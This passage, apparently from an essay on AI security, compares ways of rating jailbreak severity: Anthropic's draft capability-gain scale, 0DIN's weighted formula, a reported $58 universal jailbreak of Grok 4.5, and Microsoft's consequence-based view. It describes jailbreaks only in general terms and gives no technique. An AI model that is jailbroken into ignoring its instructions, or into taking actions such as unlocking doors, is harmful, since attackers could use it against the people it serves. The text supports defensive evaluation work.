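Judging how much an attacker gains also requires knowing what other models can do, and tests of that are becoming less useful. A company that sells continuous security testing told Axios that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). If every leading model scores near the maximum, a benchmark can't show that one of them offers attackers more than the rest.

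When severity is measured against other tools, one company's poor safeguards can also make other companies' failures look minor. FAR.AI estimated that $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If assessors count a jailbroken Grok among the tools that attackers already have, a similar jailbreak of a better-protected model adds little and gets a low rating. Anthropic's draft compares the output with "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't make clear whether those include a jailbroken competitor.

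Adding the factors together can also put very different jailbreaks on the same level. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on the other three factors has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might let an expert attack a power station, while the second is a widely usable trick with little effect. Assessors can raise the first jailbreak's rating, and probably would, but its final level would then depend on their judgement rather than the sum.

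Other scoring systems weigh different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score, from an organisation that collects reports of AI weaknesses, which it calculates as

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F).

V is the share of companies whose models are vulnerable to the jailbreak, M is the share of individual models that are vulnerable, R is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works, and F is the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.667 and 0.8 give a score of 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't account for whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, so a jailbreak that reliably extracts public facts could score 6.95 here and zero on Anthropic's scale. 0DIN's score is a reasonable measure of how widely a technique works, and a company deciding whether its own safeguards need repair might prefer it.

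None of these scores accounts for what the model is connected to. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than by the technique alone. A trick that makes the library's assistant ignore its instructions might get a visitor some help with her homework. If the library later let the assistant unlock the staff door, the trick would be as easy to find as before and would work on as many models, but a thief could use it to get in.
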